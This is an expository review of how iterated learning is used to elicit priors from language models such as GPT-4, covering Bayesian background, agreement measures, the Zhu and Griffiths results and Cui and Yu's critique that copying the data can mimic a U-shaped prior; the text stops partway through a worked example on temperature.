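# How prompts, answer formats and sampling settings change the priors elicited from language models

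## Priors, iterated learning and measures of agreement with people

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to competing hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Psychologists infer people's priors from the guesses they make when they have little evidence, and researchers have since run the same tasks on large language models. A model's "prior" is a summary that researchers infer from its answers, because they can't read prior probabilities directly from the model. To infer it, they must choose the wording of the question, the role they assign to the model, the form of the answer, the sampling temperature, the way they turn outputs into probabilities and the rule for scoring the result. One complete set of these choices is an elicitation setting.

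Some proposals for safer AI rely on systems that imitate human reasoning, in the hope that they will stay close to human judgment in situations their training never covered. When evidence is thin, as it is in a new situation, judgment depends heavily on the prior, so a match between a model's priors and people's is a natural reason to expect the model to generalize as people do. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, make the weaker claim that knowing a model's priors can help align it with human preferences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, add a scientific use, in which a model's priors stand in for human priors that nobody has yet measured. Both uses depend on measuring the model's priors reliably. If rewording the question or changing the temperature gives a different prior, a match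 with people under one setting may be due to that setting.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

How long will a man live, if all you know is his current age? Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, put this question to undergraduates and compared their guesses with the answer from Bayes' rule:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

Here h is a hypothesis (the man's total lifespan) and d is the evidence (his current age). The prior, p(h), is the probability of each lifespan before we know his age. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used actuarial data to approximate it as a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16, leaving infant mortality aside. The likelihood, p(d|h), is the probability of meeting him at this age if his lifespan were h. They assumed that we are equally likely to meet him at any point in his life, so the likelihood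 is 1/h for every age up to h and zero beyond it. The posterior, p(h|d), combines the prior and the likelihood, and p(d) only scales the posterior probabilities so that they sum to 1.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a man can die only at 50, 70 or 90, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and you meet him at 60. The likelihoods are 0, 1/70 and 1/90. Multiplying each by its prior and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 0, about 0.68 and about 0.32. His age rules out death at 50 and slightly raises the probability of death at 70 relative to 90.

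To turn a posterior into a single guess, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took its median, which for a man's lifespan is the age he is as likely to die before as after. With the full bell curve as the prior, the guess stays near 75 for a man of 18, 39 or 51, then rises slowly for older men, staying a little above their current age. Other quantities have priors of other shapes. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the best guess for a film's total is a fixed multiple of what it has earned so far. A film that has made $40 million is predicted to make about $60 million, and one that has made $6 million is predicted to make $9 million. The same multiple would be wrong for lifespans, because it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15.

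The students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for lifespans, film grosses, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. They guessed too high for the reigns of pharaohs. A separate group of 35 students estimated a typical reign at 30 years, and when Griffiths and Tenenbaum built the prior from that mistaken figure, the Bayesian predictions fitted the guesses. People's guesses can therefore reveal their prior even when it is inaccurate.

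But each student gave only one guess per quantity, and Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) objected in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* that the fit might come from averaging over a crowd. In their alternative, each person remembers a couple of examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smallest one that is still possible. With enough such people, the median answers look Bayesian even though no individual knows the distribution. Single guesses could not show which explanation was right, which is one reason psychologists turned to a procedure that uses many guesses in sequence.

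### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each answer is used to generate the evidence for the next question. Zhu and Griffiths illustrate this with a language model's predictions of lifespans. They tell the model that a man is 20 and ask what age he might reach, and it answers 65. A computer then draws a random age between 1 and 65, and gets 51. The model predicts that a man of 51 will reach 78. The next draw, between 1 and 78, is 32, the model answers 89, and the process continues. The early answers depend on the starting age, but after enough rounds, if certain assumptions hold, the answers behave like random draws from the model's prior.

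Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved this while studying how languages change as one generation learns from another. Each learner in their chain sees data d, draws a hypothesis h from the posterior p(h|d), and then produces new data from p(d|h) for the next learner. Now suppose that at some point the hypotheses in the chain already follow the prior. The data that come out of them then occur with probability p(d), and the probability that the next learner picks h is

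Σ_d p(h|d) p(d) = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis sum to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior it stays there, which makes the prior the chain's stationary distribution. Iterated learning is equivalent to Gibbs sampling, a method already known in statistics, which draws from a joint distribution by redrawing each variable in turn, given the current values of the others. Here the variables are h and d.

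The chain also converges to the prior when it starts elsewhere, and a small case from the same paper shows how fast this can happen. Each learner hears one utterance and must decide which of two languages the speaker uses. The languages agree on half of the objects that come up, speakers err 5% of the time, and every learner gives the first language a prior probability of 0.6. With these values, Griffiths and Kalish's formulas imply that the remaining distance to the prior shrinks by about 60% with each learner. If the chain starts with a speaker of the first language, the probability of finding that language is 0.76 after one learner, 0.66 after two and 0.60 after five. If it starts with a speaker of the second, the probability of finding the first language is 0.36, 0.50 and 0.59 after the same numbers of learners.

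The result depends on several assumptions, some of which are safer than others for a language model. One is that all learners share the same prior. This is doubtful for a group of people, but a model with fixed weights, asked the same question in a fresh conversation each time, nearly satisfies it by construction.

Learners must also assume a likelihood that matches how the experimenter actually draws the data. This assumption is easy to violate. A respondent who hears that a man is 51 might discard every lifespan below 51 and leave the rest of the prior as it was. That would be right for a man chosen because he is 51, but under the 1/h likelihood the respondent should also weight each remaining lifespan h by 1/h. Without that weighting, the chain settles on the prior multiplied by the lifespan. The mean of the bell curve described above then moves from 75 to about 78, which is a small error.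 For film grosses, which have a long tail of blockbusters, the same reading of the question would badly inflate the measured prior.

The answers must also be random draws from the posterior. If the learner always gives the most probable hypothesis, the chain leads to a different distribution. The chain must run long enough and be able to move between all the hypotheses. If it has several states that it can enter but never leave, it will get stuck in one of them, and the starting point affects which one. The usual check is to start chains from very different values and see whether they converge.

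All of this assumes that a language model updates on its prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested this assumption with biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates, with deviations due mainly to miscalibrated priors. The result is encouraging, but coin flips are among the simplest inference problems.

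Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. In their account, it includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to arrive at, such as limits on memory and information from other domains. For a language model, the wording of the prompt could easily be one of these influences. Even where every assumption holds, then, a prior implies nothing about probabilities that the learner keeps in its head.

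In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) used the procedure to answer the objection about crowds. Thirty-five people each worked through eight chains of 20 predictions, with the chains shuffled together and the lifespan chains starting from ages between 18 and 96. If people relied on two remembered examples, almost all of them should have settled on repeating a single answer within ten rounds, but this did not happen. Chains with different starting values became statistically indistinguishable within one to four trials, and the pooled answers from the last ten trials often resembled the real distributions. Zhu and Griffiths later used these pooled answers as the human priors for everyday quantities when they compared GPT-4 with people.

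### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability at its step.

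Whoever runs the model can often set the temperature, T. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "75" a probability of 0.6, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "85" a probability of 0.1. The same scores yield probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top answer approaches 1. Only T = 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and Zhu and Griffiths used that setting because it fits the idea of sampling from the posterior.

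But a temperature of 1 only guarantees draws from the model's distribution over text, which are not necessarily posterior samples. When people write down how long a 39-year-old will live, they usually give a best guess, and best guesses vary far less than actual ages at death. A model that imitated such writing perfectly would answer "78" or "80" repeatedly, and a researcher who treated the answers as samples would conclude that the model assigns almost no probability to early death.

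Instruction tuning can also change the priors elicited from a model. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, more questions or the rest of an imagined web page. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and on ratings of its responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. This second stage shifts the token probabilities toward responses that raters or reward systems prefer. It doesn't require the model to give each answer as often as that answer is true, or as often as a person would give it. All six models that Cui and Yu ran through iterated learning, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, were instruction-tuned, so the priors they measured describe the models after that shift.

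### Measures of agreement

The loosest way to judge whether a model's distribution agrees with people's is to compare their plots by eye. Zhu and Griffiths had to do this because the human results were available to them only as published figures. A slightly stricter test is whether the two distributions have the same mode, or most frequent answer.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the same amount to every number in one set doesn't change r, so guesses of 60, 70 and 80 years correlate perfectly with guesses of 70, 80 and 90. Root-mean-squared deviation (RMSD) does change with such a shift. It is the square root of the average squared difference between paired numbers, which is 10 years in this example.

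Both measures can apply to quantiles as well as to raw numbers, pairing the 10th percentile of one distribution with the 10th percentile of the other, and so on. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared people with their Bayesian model in this way and reported an average r² of 0.93 across six quantities. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because quantiles always increase and any two increasing sequences tend to correlate. Even a flat distribution and a bell curve give an r² of about 0.95. The study's RMSD values are more informative. They averaged 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for the model with two remembered examples, though these averages mix units (dollars, lines, years, minutes). For lifespans alone, the two-example model did slightly better, at 6.4 years against 7.4, so the case against it for that quantity rests on how individuals behaved along the chain.

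Total variation distance compares whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It ignores how far apart the answers are, so a model that always answers 80 is at distance 1 both from a person who always answers 81 and from a person who always answers 20. Wasserstein distance does account for how far apart the answers are. If each distribution is a heap of sand along a ruler, it is the smallest average distance the sand must be moved to turn one heap into the other. It is measured in the units of the quantity itself, so the distance between always answering 80 years and always answering 81 is one year.

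The measures can disagree sharply, as two invented lifespan distributions show.

| Lifespan | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both have their mode at 80, and the two columns of probabilities correlate at 0.81, but the distributions still differ substantially, with a total variation distance of 0.60 and a Wasserstein distance of 10 years. The people in this example expect half of all men to die by 70, while the model assigns no probability to death by that age.

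Each of these distances also needs a baseline, because a finite run of answers never reproduces a distribution exactly. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that people's answers about poem lengths seemed to depart from the true distribution. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when they compared those answers with what a perfect Bayesian would have answered on the same trials.

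## The agreement reported between GPT-4 and people

The most direct comparison between a language model's priors and people's used OpenAI's GPT-4. Zhu and Griffiths released the study as a preprint in June 2024 and published a shorter version in the 2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. In the later version, they identify the model as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

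For each task they ran 100 chains of iterated learning, each with 12 rounds, at a temperature of 1. They prompted GPT-4 to give only a single value, hoping to get quick, intuitive answers. They treated the answers from the twelfth round, one per chain, as a sample from GPT-4's prior. All the tasks came from three families that psychologists had already studied in people, so each result could be compared with human data.

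### Causal strength

Suppose that a gene sometimes turns on by itself and that a protein may also turn it on. Let w₀ be the probability that background factors turn the gene on, and w₁ the probability that the protein does. If the two act independently, the gene stays off only when both fail. With the protein present, the probability that the gene turns on is therefore

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

This is the noisy-OR rule. If the protein turns genes off instead, the gene is on only when the background turns it on and the protein fails to turn it off. Under this rule, called noisy-AND-NOT, the gene is on with probability w₀(1 − w₁).

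A chain might start with w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7. The gene then turns on in 30% of DNA fragments without the protein and 79% of fragments with it. A computer simulates 16 fragments of each kind using these probabilities, and the gene might turn on in 5 without the protein and 13 with it. GPT-4 receives these counts and estimates how many of 100 unexposed fragments would turn on, and how many of 100 fragments that are currently off would turn on when exposed to the protein. Dividing the answers by 100 gives the next w₀ and w₁. Zhu and Griffiths started 25 chains from each of the four combinations of 0.3 and 0.7. By their statistical test, the chains converged by round 7 when the protein turned genes on and by round 8 when it turned them off.

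Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, had given this task to 432 people. The story, starting values and sample sizes were the same, but people saw pictures of the fragments and answered with a slider. They expected the protein to be strong whether the background was strong or weak. Their answers clustered at the extremes, where a cause either always works or never does. Zhu and Griffiths judged that GPT-4's distributions closely resembled the human ones, both for proteins that turn genes on and for those that turn them off.

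However, the human chains had only partly converged. After 12 rounds, people's estimates of the protein's strength averaged about 80 out of 100 regardless of the starting value, but their estimates of the background strength still depended on the starting value. For proteins that turn genes on, the background estimates averaged 59 in chains that had started high and 40 in chains that had started low. Yeung and Griffiths ran a simulation with a uniform prior and found that convergence would take about 30 rounds, which they thought might bore or tire participants. Zhu and Griffiths therefore compared GPT-4's estimates of background strength with a human distribution that had not yet converged.

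### Coin flips

In the coin task, GPT-4 receives the results of 10 flips and predicts the number of heads in 100 more flips of the same coin. If it predicts 70, the computer simulates 10 flips with a 0.7 chance of heads and gives GPT-4 the results for its next prediction. Each chain of predictions started from a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads.

Over 12 rounds, GPT-4's answers moved into a U shape, with most close to 0 or 100 heads. Read as a prior, this distribution puts most of the probability on coins that almost always land on the same side, which is a strange prior for coins. Cui and Yu argue that a model that merely repeats the proportion it has just seen would produce the same shape.

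Zhu and Griffiths report that this prior matches the human one, but neither human figure they show comes from people predicting coin flips. One shows how often phrases for different probabilities occur in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. The other shows chains from a 2009 study by Reali and Griffiths, in which people learned how often each of two words was used to name an object. These figures may reflect a general human tendency toward extreme proportions, but they aren't evidence of what people expect from coins.

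It is also odd that Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as converged after one round, since they describe the distribution as shifting gradually toward its final shape. For the causal task, they name the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to be higher than those in another. If they used it for the coin task too, it could easily have missed answers spreading evenly from the middle toward both ends.

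### Everyday quantities

The third family covers the six quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues had analyzed in people. Each chain works like the lifespan example in the previous section, but replaces the man's age with another quantity, such as a film's earnings so far. The starting values and speed of convergence differed considerably between the two studies.

| Quantity | Highest possible start, GPT-4 | Range of starts, people | Rounds to converge, GPT-4 | Rounds to converge, people |
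|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male lifespan (years) | 150 | 18–96 | 2 | 2 |
| Film gross ($ million) | 3,000 | 1–100 | 11 | 2 |
| Poem length (lines) | 200 | 2–67 | 10 | 2 |
| Pharaoh's reign (years) | 100 | 1–23 | 8 | 1 |
| Film running time (minutes) | 800 | 30–110 | 5 | 1 |
| Cake baking time (minutes) | 120 | 10–70 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4's slower convergence may be due to its more extreme starting values. The human chains may also have converged later than reported, because with 35 people divided among five starting values, the test for convergence could detect only large differences. For film grosses, GPT-4's chains converged just one round before Zhu and Griffiths took their sample.

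GPT-4's mode reportedly matched the human mode for all six quantities. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs, where GPT-4's answers were more accurate than people's.

The two sets of answers also vary for different reasons. The human distributions pool answers from 35 people, so part of their spread comes from disagreement between people. GPT-4's distributions each contain 100 answers, and all of their spread comes from random sampling and the different values in its prompts. A model could match the typical person's prior and still produce a narrower distribution than the group.

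### What a comparison by eye can detect

Zhu and Griffiths compared published plots by eye. This is enough to catch large differences, such as a prior with one peak where people's has two, or a typical film gross ten times too high, but it is much less informative about spread and rare outcomes. They also set no threshold for how different two plots must look to count as a mismatch.

Modes are especially easy to match. Suppose a respondent's prior for lifespans is exactly the bell curve from the previous section, with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, but the respondent always answers with the posterior median instead of sampling from the posterior. More than four-fifths of the answers in the lifespan chain would then fall between 71 and 79, a range that contains only about a fifth of the lifespans in the prior. A histogram of the answers with ten-year bars would still peak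 in the right place.

With only 100 answers, even the position of the histogram's peak is uncertain. If two neighboring bars had expected shares of 12% and 10%, the 10% bar would come out taller in about three in ten samples of that size.

The spread of a prior affects how far new evidence moves a belief. Suppose two people both expect a man to live to 75, one with a standard deviation of 16 years and the other with a standard deviation of 4. A doctor then estimates, with a standard error of 8 years, that he will die at 55. If all the distributions are bell curves, Bayes' rule moves the first person's expectation to 59 and the second's to 71, a difference of 12 years even though their priors had the same mode.

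In the proceedings version, Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's. GPT-4 may have narrower expectations, or it may have given best guesses instead of samples, which a request for a single predicted value might encourage. The plots can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhu and Griffiths could have made some numerical comparisons between GPT-4 and people even without the raw human data. Yeung and Griffiths published the means and standard deviations of people's final answers (the standard deviations were about 37 for the background strength and 33 for the protein). Reporting the same statistics for GPT-4 would have shown how much less variable its answers were.

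Models' priors can differ numerically from people's by a sizable amount even where the overall pattern seems human. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which used a different task, the median prior was 90 for GPT-4o and 80 for people. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had priors about 1.8 standard deviations higher than people's.

### The settings that stayed fixed

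Each result above comes from a single elicitation setting, except that the preprint repeated the causal task with four other cover stories. The table lists Zhu and Griffiths's choices and some alternatives.

| Choice | What they used | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of GPT-4 | Other models, or a base model without instruction tuning |
| Temperature | 1 | Lower or higher values |
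| Readout | One sampled answer per question | Token probabilities, repeated sampling or a stated distribution |
| Reasoning | An immediate answer | Written reasoning before the answer |
| Answer format | A single number, with proportions as counts out of 100 | A range, a probability or a choice between options |
| Role instruction | Experiment participant for coins, researcher for genes, expert for everyday quantities | No role, or one role for every task |
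| Wording | One version of each question | Paraphrases, or the exact questions people saw |
| Amount of evidence | 10 flips, 16 fragments of each kind, one current value | More or less evidence |
| Starting values | Fixed probabilities, or a fixed maximum for each quantity | The human starting values for every task |
| Rule for drawing new evidence | Binomial draws for coins and genes, uniform draws for everyday quantities | Any other rule that fits the question |
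| Sample from the chain | The answer in round 12 | Longer chains, or answers pooled over several rounds |
| Comparison with people | Visual | Differences in mean and spread, or a distance between distributions |

Fixing these choices was reasonable for a first demonstration that the method works. But the preprint also presents the method as a way to "robustly recover human-like priors", and that claim would require checking that the priors stay similar when these choices change.

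The role GPT-4 was given also changed with the subject. It answered as a participant in the coin task and as an expert on lifespans, so a difference between those results could come from the role as well as the subject. GPT-4 was also asked to answer immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, so a prior measured without reasoning may differ from the one they show in normal use.

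The proceedings version mainly changes the wording of the claims. In the preprint, Zhu and Griffiths write that GPT-4's coin prior matches human priors, while in the proceedings they write that it closely mirrors the overall shape of human priors. The later wording is closer to what a visual comparison can support. The proceedings version adds no models or robustness checks, and it leaves out the four alternative cover stories.

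### Events with no human benchmark

Zhu and Griffiths then applied the method to three events for which nobody had measured human priors: the arrival of superhuman AI, an end to carbon emissions and a colony on Mars. When they asked GPT-4 directly, most answers began with an apology for being unable to predict the event, and any dates were vague, such as "somewhere between 2040 and 2100". With iterated learning, they avoided this by using conditional questions. For example, they asked when AI might surpass human capabilities in all areas if it reaches human-level intelligence by 2035. They then replaced 2035 with a random year between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. The other two questions worked the same way, with fully renewable energy as the step before zero emissions and a Moon colony as the step before Mars.

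The chains for AI and emissions converged after five rounds, and those for Mars after nine. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. Zhu and Griffiths consider these priors plausible and likely to resemble people's own.

These dates depend on how the computer draws the years. Zhu and Griffiths drew them uniformly to minimize assumptions about how the two steps are related, but a uniform draw is also an assumption. A respondent might believe that human-level AI will arrive in 2100 and superhuman AI ten years later. Given 2035 as the year of human-level AI, this respondent answers 2045 for superhuman AI, and given 2060, answers 2070. In the chain, these answers settle into a distribution with a median of about 2043, even though the respondent expects superhuman AI in 2110. If the computer drew years from 2030 onward instead of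 2024, the median would be about 2049.

GPT-4 may not have answered this way, but its chain would still converge if it had, since the imaginary respondent's chain converges from any starting year. More generally, a chain can converge even when there is no single underlying belief to recover. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) applies Gibbs sampling to language models, and the stationary distribution there is a compromise among the model's answers to separate conditional questions.

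With lifespans, a researcher could notice an error of several decades from the human data. Researchers have no such data for these three events. As the closest substitute, Zhu and Griffiths cite an expert survey in a footnote, in which experts gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The survey measures expert forecasts rather than ordinary people's priors, and the same forecast had been 2060 only a year earlier. If a different role or a reworded question had moved GPT-4's median from 2042 to 2060, researchers could not have told from human data which answer was closer to people's expectations.

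### Evidence from other models

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is by Cui and Yu, who gave the coin and lifespan prompts to six models from 2024. The lifespan result held up well, with all six models settling on similar distributions, but the coin result did not. The answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku formed a hump around one half, and those of Llama 3.1 70B leaned toward few heads. None of these three models produced the U shape that Zhu and Griffiths had described as human-like.

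In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) ran related experiments on three small models newer than GPT-4, from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families. They asked each model how many places a cipher had shifted the letters of a text, but the text was a random string, so every shift was equally plausible. Each model still preferred some shifts to others, and the preferences differed from model to model. Cheng and colleagues measured these preferences using token probabilities rather than iterated learning.

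Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, compared about 30 models with people on questions about cause and effect. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered without reasoning first, its judgments had a correlation of about 0.85 with people's. When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one is present should make the other less likely. This adjustment was larger in 24 of the 30 models than in people.

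## Sampling temperature and near-deterministic answers

Iterated learning recovers a prior only if each answer is a random draw from the posterior, which Zhu and Griffiths call the key assumption of their method. Cui and Yu object that a temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee such draws, because a model can still give nearly the same answer every time. In the coin task, such a model's answers can form a U-shaped "prior" even if they don't depend on any prior.

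### How copying the data produces a U shape

Suppose a model sees ω heads in N flips and always predicts the same proportion in the next 100, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 heads in 100. This answer is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed flips most probable. The computer then flips a coin N times with a chance of heads of ω/N, so the next number of heads is

ω′ ~ Binomial(N, ω/N)

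If all ten flips come up heads, the model answers 100, the next ten flips are certain to be heads, and the chain never leaves that state. It also never leaves the state with zero heads. Cui and Yu call these two outcomes absorbing states. From any other state, the chain moves between states until it reaches one of them.

The share of chains that end at each extreme follows from the average. A binomial draw with these values has a mean of N × ω/N = ω, so the expected number of heads stays the same from round to round. In the long run every chain has either 0 or N heads, so the expected number is also N times the probability of ending at N. Setting this equal to the starting value ω₀ gives

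P(all heads) = ω₀ / N

Chains that start with 7 heads in 10 end at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time. Chains that start with 5 heads end at each extreme half the time, which produces a symmetric U-shaped distribution.

The speed of the process has a simple formula too. Let θ be the current proportion of heads. The product θ(1−θ) is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 at either extreme, so it measures how far the chains still are from the ends. After one more round its expected value is

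E[θ′(1−θ′)] = θ − θ² − θ(1−θ)/N = (1 − 1/N) θ(1−θ)

where the last term subtracted is the variance of a proportion in N flips. With ten flips, the product loses 10% of its value per round, and after 12 rounds 0.9¹², or about 28%, remains. Population geneticists use the same equations for the Wright–Fisher model, in which a gene variant in a small population drifts to extinction or takes over without any natural selection.

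The GPT-4 experiment used ten flips per round and starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With a copying model, about two-thirds of the chains would be stuck at 0 or 100 heads by the twelfth answer. The starting values average 0.5, so about as many chains would be stuck at 0 as at 100. The distribution would therefore shift gradually toward a symmetric U, which is how Zhu and Griffiths describe GPT-4's answers.

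The causal task may have the same weakness. A model that estimates the background strength as the observed proportion of unexposed DNA fragments follows the same process, with 16 fragments instead of ten flips. Its answers also drift toward the extremes, but more slowly, with about 46% of the original θ(1−θ) left after 12 rounds. Cui and Yu did not test this task.

### Which prior a copying model could have

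Cui and Yu conclude that a U shape produced by copying reflects the procedure rather than the model's beliefs. However, the copying rule is compatible with more than one prior, depending on how the model turns its posterior into a number.

If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, the most probable bias after 7 heads in 10 is exactly 0.7. A respondent with this flat prior who always reports the most probable value would copy the data. So would a respondent who always reports the posterior mean and whose prior puts nearly all its weight on coins that always land on the same side. To see why, consider the family of priors known as Beta(a, a), which are flat when a = 1, U-shaped when a is smaller and hump-shaped when it is larger. The posterior mean after ω heads in N flips is

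(ω + a) / (N + 2a)

As *a* approaches zero, the prior becomes more sharply U-shaped and the posterior mean approaches ω/N. The same answers therefore fit both a flat prior and a sharply U-shaped one. A researcher can't tell which prior produced them without knowing whether the model reports a mode, a mean or a random draw.

### Varying the starting value

Cui and Yu start the chains from different numbers of heads to test whether the model is copying or sampling. A model that samples should reach the same distribution from every start, while one that copies should end at all heads more often when it starts with more heads.

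The experiment varied the starting value, but all six models ran at a temperature of 1, so the results don't show what happens at other temperatures.

| Model | End of the coin chains | Effect of the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Split between all heads and all tails | Strong, close to ω₀/N |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | None |
| Gemma 2 2B | Away from all heads | Similar to GPT-4o, in the other direction |
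| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hump around one half | None |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Hump around one half | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Mostly few heads | None |

GPT-4o-mini showed the clearest signs of copying, as its share of chains ending at all heads rose with the starting value along the line that the copying formula predicts. The two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B, which produced no U shape, passed the test. Among these six models, the U shape appeared only in those whose answers also showed signs of copying. Cui and Yu did not run the version of GPT-4 used in the original study, so its U shape could still have come from sampling.

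GPT-4o is harder to classify. Its chains ended in the same place wherever they started, which by the stated criterion means that it was sampling. But Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, which is enough to explain the result. Suppose a model copies every proportion it sees, except that it answers 1 in 100 after seeing no heads in 10 flips. Each round at zero heads then has about a 10% chance of producing at least one head, which lets the chain move again, whereas a chain that reaches all heads stays there. Given enough rounds, every chain ends at all heads. Interpreted as a prior, this would mean that every coin always lands heads, when the model has only avoided answering "0". Gemma 2 2B tended to avoid predicting all heads.

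The lifespan chains of all six models converged. Cui and Yu interpret this as random sampling, but a respondent who always gives the posterior median for a man's lifespan would also end up with the same distribution from every starting age, because the computer's random choice of the next age supplies enough variation to move the chain. The result does show that the models did not simply repeat the evidence, since the maximum likelihood answer is the man's current age. Some expectation about lifespans influenced their answers, though the spread of that expectation could still be wrong.

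The same problem affects the humps that the Claude models produced for coins. Suppose a respondent starts from a flat prior, has seen four heads and four tails, and is asked about ten new flips. Its prior for the bias is Beta(5, 5), with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the respondent always answers with the posterior mean, the chain's distance from the center halves on average in each round, so the chain passes the test easily. Its answers settle into a hump with a standard deviation of only 0.09. A researcher who took them for samples would overstate the respondent's confidence that coins are fair.

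A genuine sampler can also fail the test if its chains are too short. For example, the U-shaped prior Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 64% of its probability to coins that land on the same side at least 99 times in 100. With this prior, each round of sampling from the posterior moves the chains' average only about 2% of the way to one half. Chains started at 0.3 and 0.7 would still average 34 and 66 heads after 12 rounds, compared with 30 and 70 for a model that copies. With about 33 chains per starting value, as in the GPT-4 study, the two patterns would be practically indistinguishable. Cui and Yu do not report the number or length of their chains or any statistical test, so it is hard to judge how well their experiment rules out slow convergence for GPT-4o-mini.

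Asking the same question many times would show more directly whether a model samples its answers or copies the observed proportion. After 7 heads in 10, the sampler with the U-shaped prior would give answers with a standard deviation of about 14 heads, while the copying model would answer 70 every time. This check needs no chain, and it would show how random the answers are before anyone interprets the distribution that a chain of them produces.

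### The convergence check for GPT-4's coin chains

Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as converged after one round, but they don't say which test they based this on in either the preprint or the later proceedings version. In both versions, they name the Mann–Whitney U test only for the causal task and don't state which groups of answers they compared.

The Mann–Whitney test compares every value in one sample with every value in the other and counts how often the value from the first sample is higher. If neither sample tends to be higher, the count is about half of all pairs. Suppose 50 chains answer 40 heads and 50 answer 60 in an early round, while 50 answer 0 and 50 answer 100 in a later round. The later answer is higher in 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs and lower in the other 5,000. The test therefore finds no difference, although the two rounds share no answers and so have a total variation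 distance of 1.

If Zhu and Griffiths used this test to compare rounds, with the three starting values pooled, a copying model would have appeared to converge immediately, because its pooled answers would be symmetric around 50 in every round. Comparing chains with different starting values would be very unlikely to show convergence at trial 1. A copying model's first answers would average 30, 50 and 70 heads, depending on the starting value. A sampler with a flat prior would average 33, 50 and 67, and one with a U-shaped prior would keep the groups further apart than that. A comparison of rounds therefore seems the more likely explanation for the table entry, but only the original analysis could confirm it.

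The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would also detect the spread. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0.5 in the example above, far more than chance would produce with 100 answers per round. It works best on distant rounds, since a slow drift may be too small to detect between consecutive rounds. Statisticians also compare the variation within each chain with the variation between chains. When chains are stuck at opposite ends, the variation within each is zero, which shows that no single chain is exploring the whole distribution.

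### The effect of cooling on a chain

Lowering the temperature makes answers less random. This can exaggerate the model's prior, but it can also erase it, as a small example shows.

Let there be two hypotheses, A with a prior probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. In each round the learner sees one piece of evidence that points to the true hypothesis 80% of the time. If the evidence points to A, the posterior probability of A is

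0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.857

and if it points to B, the posterior probability of A is 0.273. At a temperature of 1 the learner answers A with exactly these probabilities. At another temperature T, the learner raises the posterior probability of each hypothesis to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the chance of answering A becomes 0.973 after evidence for A and 0.123 after evidence for B.

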